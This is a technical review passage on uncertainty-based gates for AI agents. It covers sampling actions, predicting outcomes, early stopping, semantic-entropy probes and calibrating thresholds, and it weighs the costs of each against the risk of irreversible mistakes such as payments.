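Every sample also requires the model to read the history. Lee and colleagues report that input made up the vast majority of the tokens their web agents used. If the history averages 8,000 tokens, the model reads 800,000 tokens for the 100 action samples in the example and just over a million more for the 130 predictions.

Most of that reading is repeated, and software can process a shared beginning, or *prefix*, once and reuse the result for every sample. Each step's history then needs full processing only once, for a total of 160,000 tokens over the episode. If reused tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the action samples cost as much as 224,000 ordinary input tokens. Lee and colleagues count every input token in full, so their totals rise almost in proportion to the number of samples. The cost with prefix reuse would rise more slowly.

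Predictions can use the same stored prefix if the same model makes them and the prompt puts the history first and the proposed action last. Different instructions at the top of the prompt would prevent this reuse. A second model would have to process the history itself, so a developer who uses another company's model to avoid shared mistakes pays more for input.

Waiting time is calculated differently because samples can run in parallel. If a model writes 50 tokens per second, an action takes 3 seconds and a prediction takes 8. Five parallel action samples take about as long as one, so the 20 steps take about 60 seconds with either one or five samples per step. A prediction cannot start until its action is known, so each step with predictions takes another 8 seconds. The episode lasts 108 seconds with predictions at 6 steps and 220 seconds with predictions at all 20.

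### Predicting outcomes during training

Gao and colleagues predict outcomes only where sampled actions differ, but do so to train a policy. Their method, WM-PPO, extends PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. PPO trains the policy together with a *critic*, which here estimates the agent's chance of succeeding from a given state.

At each step of a main training run, the policy samples four actions and the agent carries out the first. If at least two differ, the world model predicts one observation for each distinct action, and the critic estimates the chance of success after each. Training then makes the action with the best estimate more likely and the other sampled actions less likely. To test how reliable these comparisons are, the method replays some runs to an earlier step, tries a different action and continues to the end. Comparisons get more weight when similar ones have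 recently matched the real results.

Skipping steps where all the sampled actions agree makes sense in this method because there are no alternatives to compare. The published counts imply that the samples differed at about 46% of the steps considered in ALFWorld, the household game, and about 60% in ScienceWorld, the simulated science tasks. Predicting outcomes at the skipped steps too would have added about 840 predictions to the 1,930 the world model made in each round of ALFWorld training.

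The table compares WM-PPO with ordinary PPO, averaged over three training runs each:

| Training | ALFWorld success | GPU-hours per round | ScienceWorld success | GPU-hours per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, similar amount of real interaction | 63.5% | 1.7 | 39.3% | 1.7 |
| PPO, more real interaction | 83.1% | 2.3 | 43.8% | 2.4 |
| WM-PPO | 87.5% | 4.6 | 52.9% | 6.4 |

Compared with PPO on a similar amount of interaction, WM-PPO took 1.3 times as long per round in ALFWorld and 1.6 times as long in ScienceWorld. The GPU-hour figures are upper limits because they count shared machines in full. Giving PPO more real interaction produced most of WM-PPO's gain in ALFWorld with half the GPU-hours, but only about a third of the gain in ScienceWorld. Predictions are therefore most useful when real interaction is slow or expensive, or when more of it doesn't help much.

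WM-PPO is not a safety gate, because the finished policy acts without the world model and nothing predicts an action's result before the agent carries it out. The policy still makes mistakes it cannot undo. In multi-stage ScienceWorld tasks, it committed to an answer too early in 22.0% of games, compared with 28.7% for PPO with similar interaction.

### Which to sample first

The agent must sample at least one action before it can predict an outcome. It can then sample more actions, or first predict the outcome of the one it has.

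Drawing actions first works well for choosing among alternatives. Gao and colleagues tested this in ALFWorld with a fixed policy that sampled four actions at each step:

| How the agent chose | Success |
|---|---|
| One sampled action | 54.4% |
| Majority vote among four | 56.9% |
| Best predicted outcome | 66.4% |
| Best real outcome, found by trying each action in a copy of the game | 70.4% |

Predicted outcomes added 9.5 points to majority voting, so they contained useful information that the votes did not. They were also more useful than the votes in training. One round of updates towards the actions with the best predicted outcomes raised the policy's own success from 57.1% to 65.3%, while updates towards the majority's choice left it at 56.9%.

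These gains come from steps where the actions differ. For an action that the agent cannot undo, the prediction should come first, whether or not other samples would agree with it. Suppose that 3 of the 14 unanimous steps in the example propose something irreversible, such as a payment, and that no other step does:

| Schedule | Output tokens | Irreversible actions with predictions |
|---|---|---|
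| Actions only | 15,000 | 0 of 3 |
| Actions first, outcomes where actions differ | 39,000 | 0 of 3 |
| Outcomes first for irreversible actions, more actions elsewhere | 19,200 | 3 of 3 |
| Actions first, outcomes where actions differ or are irreversible | 45,000 | 3 of 3 |
| Both at every step | 67,000 | 3 of 3 |

In the third row, the agent draws one action at each step (3,000 tokens). It then predicts the outcomes of the three irreversible actions (6,000) and draws four more actions at each of the other 17 steps (10,200). This uses half as many tokens as predicting only where actions differ, and it includes predictions for the most dangerous steps.

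Also sampling extra actions at the three irreversible steps would raise the total from 19,200 to 21,000 tokens. The increase is probably worthwhile, because predictions alone would not show that the agent is unsure which flight the traveller wants. A developer with a tight budget should therefore sample both actions and predictions at irreversible steps, and only actions elsewhere. Predictions at the remaining split steps are worth adding if better choices there justify another 24,000 tokens.

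This schedule depends on recognising irreversible actions. A developer can mark a payment function as irreversible in advance, which takes no model calls. Commands on a general command line are harder to classify, because the same tool can list files or delete them, and so can a script with a harmless name. If the program can't classify a command, it should treat it as irreversible.

The argument for this order rests mostly on arithmetic, and no published experiment appears to compare the schedules in a live agent. Outcome predictions can still miss the danger if the world model's predictions and the policy's actions depend on the same false assumption.

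### Stopping early

The program doesn't always need all five samples. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) traces early stopping for language models to 2023 work by Aggarwal and others, which stopped sampling once the answers agreed enough. Under a rule given in *EMS* (2026), sampling stops when the leading answer is ahead by more votes than remain, so stopping early never changes the winner. With a limit of five, three matching votes are enough, because the other two cannot overturn them. In the 20-step example, this would save two samples at each unanimous step, or 4,200 tokens in all.

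However, a stopping rule that preserves the winner can hide disagreement. If five samples would split 4–1, there is a 40% chance that the first three agree and sampling stops with an entropy of zero. For a 3–2 split, the chance is 10%. A gate needs a stopping rule that preserves the gate's decision. If the gate lets an action through when at least four of five samples agree, the program can stop once four samples match or a four-vote match is no longer possible. That saves only one sample at each unanimous step, or 2,100 tokens.

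*BARS* (2026) tests a looser rule, which stops when the last two, three or four answers are identical, and a stricter one, which waits for a statistical guarantee that stays valid however often the program checks it. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) is closer to what an entropy gate needs, because it samples until its estimate of semantic entropy is precise enough rather than until the winning answer is clear.

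Sethi (2026), in *Don't Overthink It*, tested early stopping inside an agent. The method, TrACE, samples two actions and carries out the choice if they match. Otherwise it adds one sample at a time until one action has at least 75% of the votes or the program reaches a limit of four or eight. Sethi used a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 50 school maths problems and 30 household tasks, with each household task run three times:

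| Method | Maths accuracy | Calls per problem | Household success | Calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample at temperature zero | 78% | 1.00 | 36.7% | 5.87 |
| Always four samples | 82% | 4.00 | 36.7% | 24.67 |
| TrACE, at most four | 82% | 2.68 | 36.7% | 15.07 |
| Always eight samples | 84% | 8.00 | 36.7% | 46.93 |
| TrACE, at most eight | 84% | 3.56 | 36.7% | 16.27 |

TrACE matched fixed sampling with 33–65% fewer calls. But on the household tasks, a single sample did just as well with far fewer calls. In maths, repeated sampling solved only two or three more problems out of 50.

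Stopping after two matching samples is also risky for a gate. If a model chooses one action 80% of the time and another 20% of the time, two samples match 68% of the time, while five all match only 33% of the time. With two samples, the agent would usually go ahead without any sign that the model's choices vary.

Early stopping saved time in Sethi's test, which ran on an ordinary processor. TrACE with a limit of eight samples finished the household tasks in about 14 minutes, compared with 40 for always drawing eight. But early stopping can lengthen the wait on a service that runs samples in parallel, where drawing five at once may be faster than drawing two and then adding more one by one.

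### Token measures from a single reply

Token probabilities need no extra output. They beat repeated sampling in *ReDAct* but often performed about as well as guessing in tests by Oh and colleagues. High uncertainty also doesn't always mean that more computation will help.

In *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether extra computation, such as trying out several actions before choosing one, helps more when the model's next-token probabilities are more spread out (higher *token entropy*). They used six sets of tasks and three models. On FEVER, a set of fact-checking tasks, the correlation between token entropy and the benefit of extra computation was +0.43 with Llama 3.1 and −0.16 with Phi-3.5. With Qwen3, it was positive for programming and online shopping but negative for FEVER and HotpotQA, where the agent has to find information.

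They attribute this to two kinds of steps that produce high entropy. In some, the agent has several workable options, and comparing them helps. In others, it lacks the evidence to judge any option, and further computation relies on the same incomplete evidence. The proportion of each kind depends on the task and the model. Where the signal was strong, a gate that assumed the wrong direction lowered success by 23 to 37 points, leaving the agent worse off than with no extra computation.

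The proposed remedy, DIAL, intervenes at randomly chosen steps during a trial period. At each one, it saves the state, continues from there both with and without the extra computation, and records which did better. It then trains a simple gate on these results. In most settings, the most informative input was the number of steps taken so far, which needs no extra computation to measure. The correlations are for token entropy, so they don't show that vote entropy reverses in the same way. But votes could mix the same two kinds of steps, and a developer can run the same trial using vote entropy.

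### Probes that estimate semantic entropy

A *probe* is a small classifier applied to the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes text. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained probes to estimate semantic entropy without repeated sampling, which by their estimate takes 5 to 10 times as much computation as generating a single answer.

For each training question, they saved the model's internal state, sampled ten answers and labelled their semantic entropy as high or low. The probe learned to predict the label from the internal state, so nobody had to mark the answers as right or wrong. On new questions it needs only one answer. A version that reads the state before the model writes anything did only slightly worse.

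The probes separated high from low semantic entropy with an AUROC of 0.7 to 0.95, depending on the model and questions. In one check, the researchers gave Llama 2 7B a passage containing the answer to each question. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates also fell, although the probe had never been trained on questions with such passages.

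The probes were worse than actual sampling at finding wrong answers. They were about 2 to 10 AUROC points better than probes trained directly on right and wrong answers when the questions came from an unfamiliar dataset, and about equal to them on familiar data.

A probe that perfectly estimated semantic entropy would still miss mistakes that the model repeats in every sample. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) measured semantic entropy from five samples on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and got an AUROC of only 0.58. Probes of the model's internal states scored between 0.77 and 0.92 on the same task.

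Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, trained one probe on semantic entropy and another on whether answers were correct, then trained a simple classifier on the two scores. The combination generally found more wrong answers than entropy alone, without repeated sampling. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, many right and wrong answers had a semantic entropy of zero, but the correctness probe still scored the right and wrong ones differently. The method needs labelled answers, and it helped least on the hardest medical questions, where the correctness probe was less reliable.

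An agent would save the most by using a probe for outcome predictions, which are the largest part of the output in the 20-step example. The developer could sample predictions for a few thousand logged actions and train a probe to estimate their disagreement from the model's state just after it reads the proposed action. The probe could then run at every step, including the unanimous ones, and the agent would sample full predictions only when the estimate was high. Kossen et al. and Phillips et al. tested their probes only on question answering, not on agents' outcome predictions. A probe also requires access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial models.

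### Can a deployed agent afford it?

Oh and colleagues call repeated sampling infeasible for agents with long tasks because of its cost. Matsnev agrees, since the number of calls grows with the number of samples times the number of steps. Matsnev instead uses confidence scores that the model states in its reply. Sampling is possible through black-box services because it only requires calling the model repeatedly. Oh and colleagues count this as an advantage, although Matsnev lists sampling as unavailable through such services. Neither work measures the cost of sampling in a particular deployment.

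Supporters of selective methods reply that extra computation can save tokens when the agent uses it only at uncertain steps. Lee and colleagues' gated agent used fewer tokens than majority voting on WebArena-Lite, but slightly more on Online-Mind2Web. On both, it still drew five actions at every step and used several times as many tokens as an agent that drew one. TrACE makes the sampling itself selective, but it also used more calls than single sampling. Selective sampling can therefore use less computation than uniform sampling, but the evidence doesn't show that it uses less than drawing one action per step.

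Whether the extra cost is acceptable depends on what a mistake would cost. Sampling actions everywhere and outcomes at the three irreversible steps takes 21,000 output tokens per episode. That is 18,000 more than the plain agent uses, which adds 18 cents at an assumed price of $10 per million output tokens. The gate covers this cost if it prevents the loss of a $300 fare once in every 1,600 episodes. This estimate leaves out input tokens and unnecessary interruptions. An extra 18 cents may be too much for an agent that only looks up opening hours.

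Delay may limit sampling more than money does. A customer in a live chat will notice 8 more seconds before each reply, while an agent that works overnight can predict the outcome of every action. In a live chat, the agent can limit its predictions to payments and cancellations, where a short delay is easier to justify.

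## How are thresholds set, and do they hold over a whole task?

The threshold determines how often a gate interrupts the agent, and so much of what the gate costs. UALA, CATTS and *ReDAct* set theirs in different ways, and each method controls something different:

| Gate | How the developer sets the threshold | What this controls | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| UALA, single-pass version | 0.9 quantile of uncertainty among right practice answers | Share of right answers that the gate stops | How many wrong answers get through |
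| UALA, sampling version | Average uncertainty among right practice answers | No fixed rate | Both kinds of error |
| *ReDAct* | Score that gives five large-model calls per practice game | Budget | Which mistakes the calls fix |
| CATTS | Value with the highest success among seven | Success rate | Number of extra calls |

### Three ways to choose a threshold

Han and colleagues had their model answer 500 HotpotQA training questions without tools and kept the correct answers. For the single-pass version of UALA, they set the threshold so that nine in ten of those answers had an uncertainty at or below it. On similar questions, the gate should therefore trigger an unnecessary search for about one in ten correct answers.

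A gate that passes 90% of right answers may still pass many wrong ones. Suppose the model gets 350 of 1,000 questions right, so the gate passes 315 right answers. If it stops half of the 650 wrong answers, the other 325 pass too, and only 49% of the accepted answers are right. If the same threshold instead stopped 80% of the wrong answers, 71% of the accepted answers would be right.

Han and colleagues also tried the highest and the average uncertainty as thresholds for the single-pass version, with ChatGPT on 500 new questions:

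| Threshold | Correct answers | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Highest uncertainty among right answers | 35.8% | 114 |
| 0.9 quantile | 38.2% | 403 |
| Average | 33.0% | 1,531 |

A threshold set at the highest value depends on a single unusual answer, and here it was so lenient that the agent rarely searched. A threshold set at the average was too strict. The amount of practice data mattered much less. The quantile threshold gave 37.6% to 38.2% with anywhere from 178 to 2,145 right answers in the practice set.

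The sampling version nevertheless uses the average. Suppose that for seven of ten right answers, all nine extra samples match the first answer, and that for the other three, the shares of samples that differ are 1/9, 3/9 and 5/9. The average share is 0.1, so the gate stops all three. A 0.9 quantile would stop only the last. This may partly explain why the sampling version made almost three times as many tool calls as the single-pass version.

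Both versions reuse their threshold after a search to avoid calibrating a second time. But the model's uncertainty may be quite different once it has read an article, so the one-in-ten rate may not hold for those answers.

*ReDAct* chooses its threshold to meet a target of five large-model calls per game. The small model played the 100 practice games alone, and the researchers treated every uncertainty score it produced as a possible threshold. They kept the one that came closest to the target, which puts about a fifth of the steps above the threshold. This method requires no labels and no calls to the large model. However, a small model that made half as many mistakes would get a new threshold that still handed over five steps per game.

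For CATTS, Lee and colleagues ran the agent with seven thresholds from 0.2 to 0.8 and compared the success rates. To see how many tasks such a search needs, they repeatedly drew a random share of the tasks, chose the best threshold on those, and looked up its success rate on the whole benchmark. The *regret* is how far this falls short of the best threshold for the whole benchmark. These are the averages over 200 draws, with ten sampled actions per step:

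| Gate and benchmark | Regret with 10% of tasks | Regret with 50% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy, WebArena-Lite | 0.99 points | 0.77 points |
| Margin, WebArena-Lite | 1.01 points | 0.55 points |
| Entropy, Online-Mind2Web | 1.08 points | 0.49 points |
| Margin, Online-Mind2Web | 1.81 points | 0.56 points |

Lee and colleagues say the regret with 10% of the tasks is at most 1.1 points, but this is true in only three of the four settings.

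The regret is small mainly because the thresholds give similar success rates. On WebArena-Lite, choosing one of the seven at random would give an average regret of 1.7 points for the entropy gate and 1.3 for the margin gate. Searching on about 16 tasks therefore gained less than a point over a random choice. The entropy gate's success rate was 47.9% at a threshold of 0.2, 44.2% at 0.4 and 47.3% at 0.7, which looks more like chance than a real difference between thresholds.

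The regret is measured on the whole benchmark, including the tasks used to choose the threshold, so it looks smaller than it would on new tasks. This matters most for a variant with a separate threshold for each website. With thresholds chosen on half of the tasks, this variant beat the best single threshold on WebArena-Lite by 2.1 points for the entropy gate. Lee and colleagues attribute the gain to real differences between websites. But the benchmark has only 33 tasks per website on average, so choosing whichever of seven thresholds did best on half of them, then counting those same tasks in the score, could produce a similar gain by chance. Lee and colleagues suggest a threshold of 0.5 for developers with no practice tasks.

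### A gate changes the steps that follow

UALA and *ReDAct* set their thresholds using scores from a model working without help. Once the gate is on, help changes some of the agent's actions, so every later step starts from a different history. The scores at those steps may differ from those used to set the threshold. CATTS largely avoids this problem because it measures each threshold's success rate in runs with the gate on.

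*ReDAct* describes this shift as a limitation of its method. The effect is visible in its results, where gated agents averaged 2.9 to 3.7 large-model calls per game in ALFWorld and 3.5 to 5.1 in MiniGrid, against a target of five.

The MiniGrid results for Qwen3-80B and GPT-5.2 can help explain why the agent made 3.5 calls per game rather than five. Alone, the small model solved 85.5% of games in an average of 26.5 steps and used all 50 steps in the rest, for an overall average of about 29.9 steps per game. Five calls would be 16.7% of those steps. With the perplexity gate, the agent solved more games and solved them faster, so the average fell to about 25.4 steps. If 16.7% of steps had still been above the threshold, the agent would have made 4.2 calls per game.

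So the large model's help seems to have shortened the games and left the small model less uncertain during the remaining steps. Random handovers are a useful check because their rate doesn't depend on uncertainty. They averaged 4.46 calls per game, almost exactly the 4.49 expected from shorter games alone. The estimate assumes that the practice games were about as hard as the test games.

*ReDAct* describes the shift as mild, and making fewer calls than planned is harmless when the threshold is meant to keep to a budget. The shift could matter more when the threshold is meant to limit mistakes. If help removes the mistakes that the small model was uncertain about, the remaining mistakes will tend to have low uncertainty scores, and the gate will catch a smaller share of them than it did in the runs used to set the threshold.

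As a remedy, *ReDAct* proposes, but does not test, calibrating with the gate on during a warm-up period and adjusting the threshold until the number of calls settles at the target. The warm-up needs the large model, so this gives up one advantage of the original procedure.

### From one step to twenty

Even a threshold that works perfectly at each step does not determine how often the agent completes a task. Suppose a gated agent gets each of 20 steps right 98% of the time, and any mistake ruins the task. The success rate depends on how the mistakes are distributed across tasks:

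| How mistakes fall | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Never more than one in the same task | 60% |
| Independently | 67% |
| Always together | 98% |

The middle figure is $0.98^{20}$. In the last row, the agent gets every step wrong in 2% of tasks and every step right in the others. If mistakes are independent but the agent repairs half of them, only 1% of steps cause lasting damage and it completes 82% of tasks.

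False alarms also add up over a task. A gate that stopped one correct step in ten would interrupt 88% of faultless 20-step runs if its false alarms were independent. UALA's quantile makes sense for a system that answers one question, but would be far too strict if applied at every step of a long task.

Lin and colleagues make the general point with a proof about calibration. A confidence score is *calibrated* if steps scored at 90% are right 90% of the time, and likewise for every other value. If an agent's two steps both succeed when a single coin flip lands heads and both fail when it lands tails, a score of 50% at each step is calibrated. Multiplying the two scores gives 25%, but the agent completes the task half the time. If the first step instead needs heads and the second needs tails on the same flip, the scores are still calibrated, but the agent never completes the task.

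For two steps with success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and correlation $\rho$, the chance that both succeed is

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho \sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

In the coin example this is $0.25 + 0.25\rho$, which gives 50% when $\rho$ is 1 and zero when $\rho$ is −1.

The proof assumes that the agent can never repair a failed step and that each step is judged by its own local goal. If a step counted as successful only when the task could still be completed afterwards, the second coin example would no longer work, because a first step that guaranteed later failure would itself count as a failure. But nobody can observe that kind of success while the agent is running.

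Lin and colleagues also measured whether mistakes cluster in practice. In ALFWorld, mistakes clustered with both models tested, so multiplying the success rates of individual steps underestimated how often the agent made no mistakes. In chains of linked questions, they found a positive correlation between mistakes in only one of four conditions, and it was barely distinguishable from zero. Because clustering makes the product too low, it can't explain a case where an agent's stated confidences multiply to far more than its real success rate. In that case, the stated confidences are probably too high.

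The probability of completing a task without a mistake is the product of each step's probability of success given that all earlier steps succeeded. This is true however the mistakes are related, but the probabilities for late steps are hard to estimate. With a 2% failure rate at each step, only about 370 of 1,000 test runs reach step 50 without a mistake, and only about seven of those fail at that step.

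Lin and colleagues propose checking calibration separately at several points in a run. Pooling the checks can hide serious errors. Suppose an agent always puts its chance of completing the task at 60%. Of 300 runs checked at step 5, 70% succeed, and of the 100 still going at step 40, 30% succeed. Overall, 240 of the 400 checks, or 60%, come from successful runs, so the agent looks perfectly calibrated even though its estimate at step 40 is twice the actual success rate.

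They tested this with four models on three sets of tasks, with runs of up to 50 steps. Pooling did hide overconfidence that appeared only late in the runs. The agents' stated confidence also did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Although these experiments tested stated confidence rather than disagreement among samples, a developer should still check a gate's threshold separately for early and late steps.

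### Uncertainty inherited from earlier decisions

Next-action disagreement is measured with the history held fixed, so it ignores the possibility that the history itself could easily have been different. *UProp* tries to include this. It divides the uncertainty about a decision $y_t$, for a task $x$, into two parts:

$$H(y_t \mid x) = H(y_t \mid y_{1:t-1}, x) + I(y_t;\, y_{1:t-1} \mid x)$$

The first term is the *intrinsic* uncertainty that remains once the earlier decisions are known. The second is the uncertainty that the current decision inherits from earlier ones, which *UProp* calls *extrinsic*.

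Suppose an agent looking for a cheap flight to London is equally likely to search for flights to Heathrow or to Gatwick, and then always books the cheapest one it finds. At the booking step, all the sampled actions agree, so the intrinsic uncertainty is zero. But the flight it books depends on an arbitrary choice one step earlier, so the inherited uncertainty is 0.69 nats. A gate at the booking step would let the agent proceed, and only a gate at the search step could have detected the split.

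*UProp* leaves out uncertainty about what an action will cause, such as whether the airline will accept the booking, although the name "extrinsic" is easily misread as referring to it.

Calculating the inherited uncertainty exactly would mean exploring every possible sequence of decisions, so *UProp* estimates it from samples. It runs each task ten times, sampling ten actions at every step and continuing with one of them. It uses the difference between the chosen action's text and the alternatives to estimate how much uncertainty a later step inherits. A task with eight steps requires about 800 sampled actions.

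*UProp* predicted wrong final answers somewhat better than existing measures averaged over the same samples. Across five models, its average AUROC was 0.771 on AgentBench-OS, a set of 144 tasks on a Linux computer, against 0.748 for the best alternative. On the yes-or-no questions of StrategyQA, it was 0.628 against 0.593. An alternative sometimes scored higher on individual models, as with GPT-3.5 on StrategyQA, where *UProp* scored 0.604 and the best alternative 0.623.

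Removing either part lowered the AUROC on AgentBench-OS, by 4.4 to 6.7 points for the inherited part and 1.1 to 7.4 points for the intrinsic part, depending on the model. The inherited part made up most of the estimated uncertainty after the first few steps. This is partly because the method adds a term for every earlier decision, which tends to make the inherited part grow as the run continues.

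This method needs ten complete runs of the task, so a live agent cannot use it directly. The agent could instead record the disagreement at each step and apply a stricter threshold to later steps that depend on a choice where the samples disagreed, which would take less computation. In the flight example, the agent would then check with the traveller before booking, even though its samples agree at that step. *UProp* does not test this rule.

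### A threshold for each signal

An agent that uses both signals needs two thresholds. Setting the action threshold requires labels that identify steps where another action would have been better. Setting the outcome threshold requires labels that identify predictions that were wrong in a way that mattered, such as a predicted refund that never came. Success rates for whole tasks, which the threshold search for CATTS used, cannot provide either kind of label.

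The agent's logs record what happened after each action, so they contain many of the outcome labels. But they contain none for the actions a gate stopped, which are the cases closest to the threshold or beyond it. For actions that are easy to undo, the program can let a small random share of the stopped ones through and record the results. For irreversible actions, the developer needs a copy of the environment or records from before the gate existed.

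The thresholds should also be set together. If each gate wrongly stops 5% of correct steps, the two together stop between 5% and 10%, depending on how often their false alarms coincide. Each gate also changes the histories the other receives, so the final calibration should be done with both switched on.

The right threshold also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. As Lin and colleagues note, opening the wrong file is easy to fix, while an email to the wrong person may not be. Suppose an interruption causes a loss of 2 units and always prevents the mistake. If a wrong prediction could be fixed at a loss of 10 units, stopping is worthwhile when the chance of one is above 20%. If it would cause a permanent loss of 300 units, the threshold is 0.67%.

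To apply these limits, the developer has to find out how often the majority prediction is wrong for each split of the votes. With some invented error rates, the decisions would be:

| Votes among five predictions | Majority prediction wrong | Reversible action | Irreversible action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1% | Proceed | Check first |
| 4–1 | 8% | Proceed | Check first |
| 3–2 | 30% | Check first | Check first |

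For the irreversible action, even unanimous predictions are wrong too often, so no threshold on the votes is strict enough. The program would have to look up the facts or ask a person every time. Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate of unanimous predictions is within the 0.67% limit would take about 450 of them in a row without an error.

Limiting the risk over a whole task can require an even stricter limit on each action. The chance of at least one permanent mistake is never more than the sum of the chances for each action, however the mistakes are related. A task with three irreversible actions, each at the 0.67% limit, could therefore have up to a 2% chance of a permanent mistake. To keep that chance below 1%, the developer would have to halve the limit for each action, and would need about 900 unanimous predictions without an error to confirm that the new limit is met.
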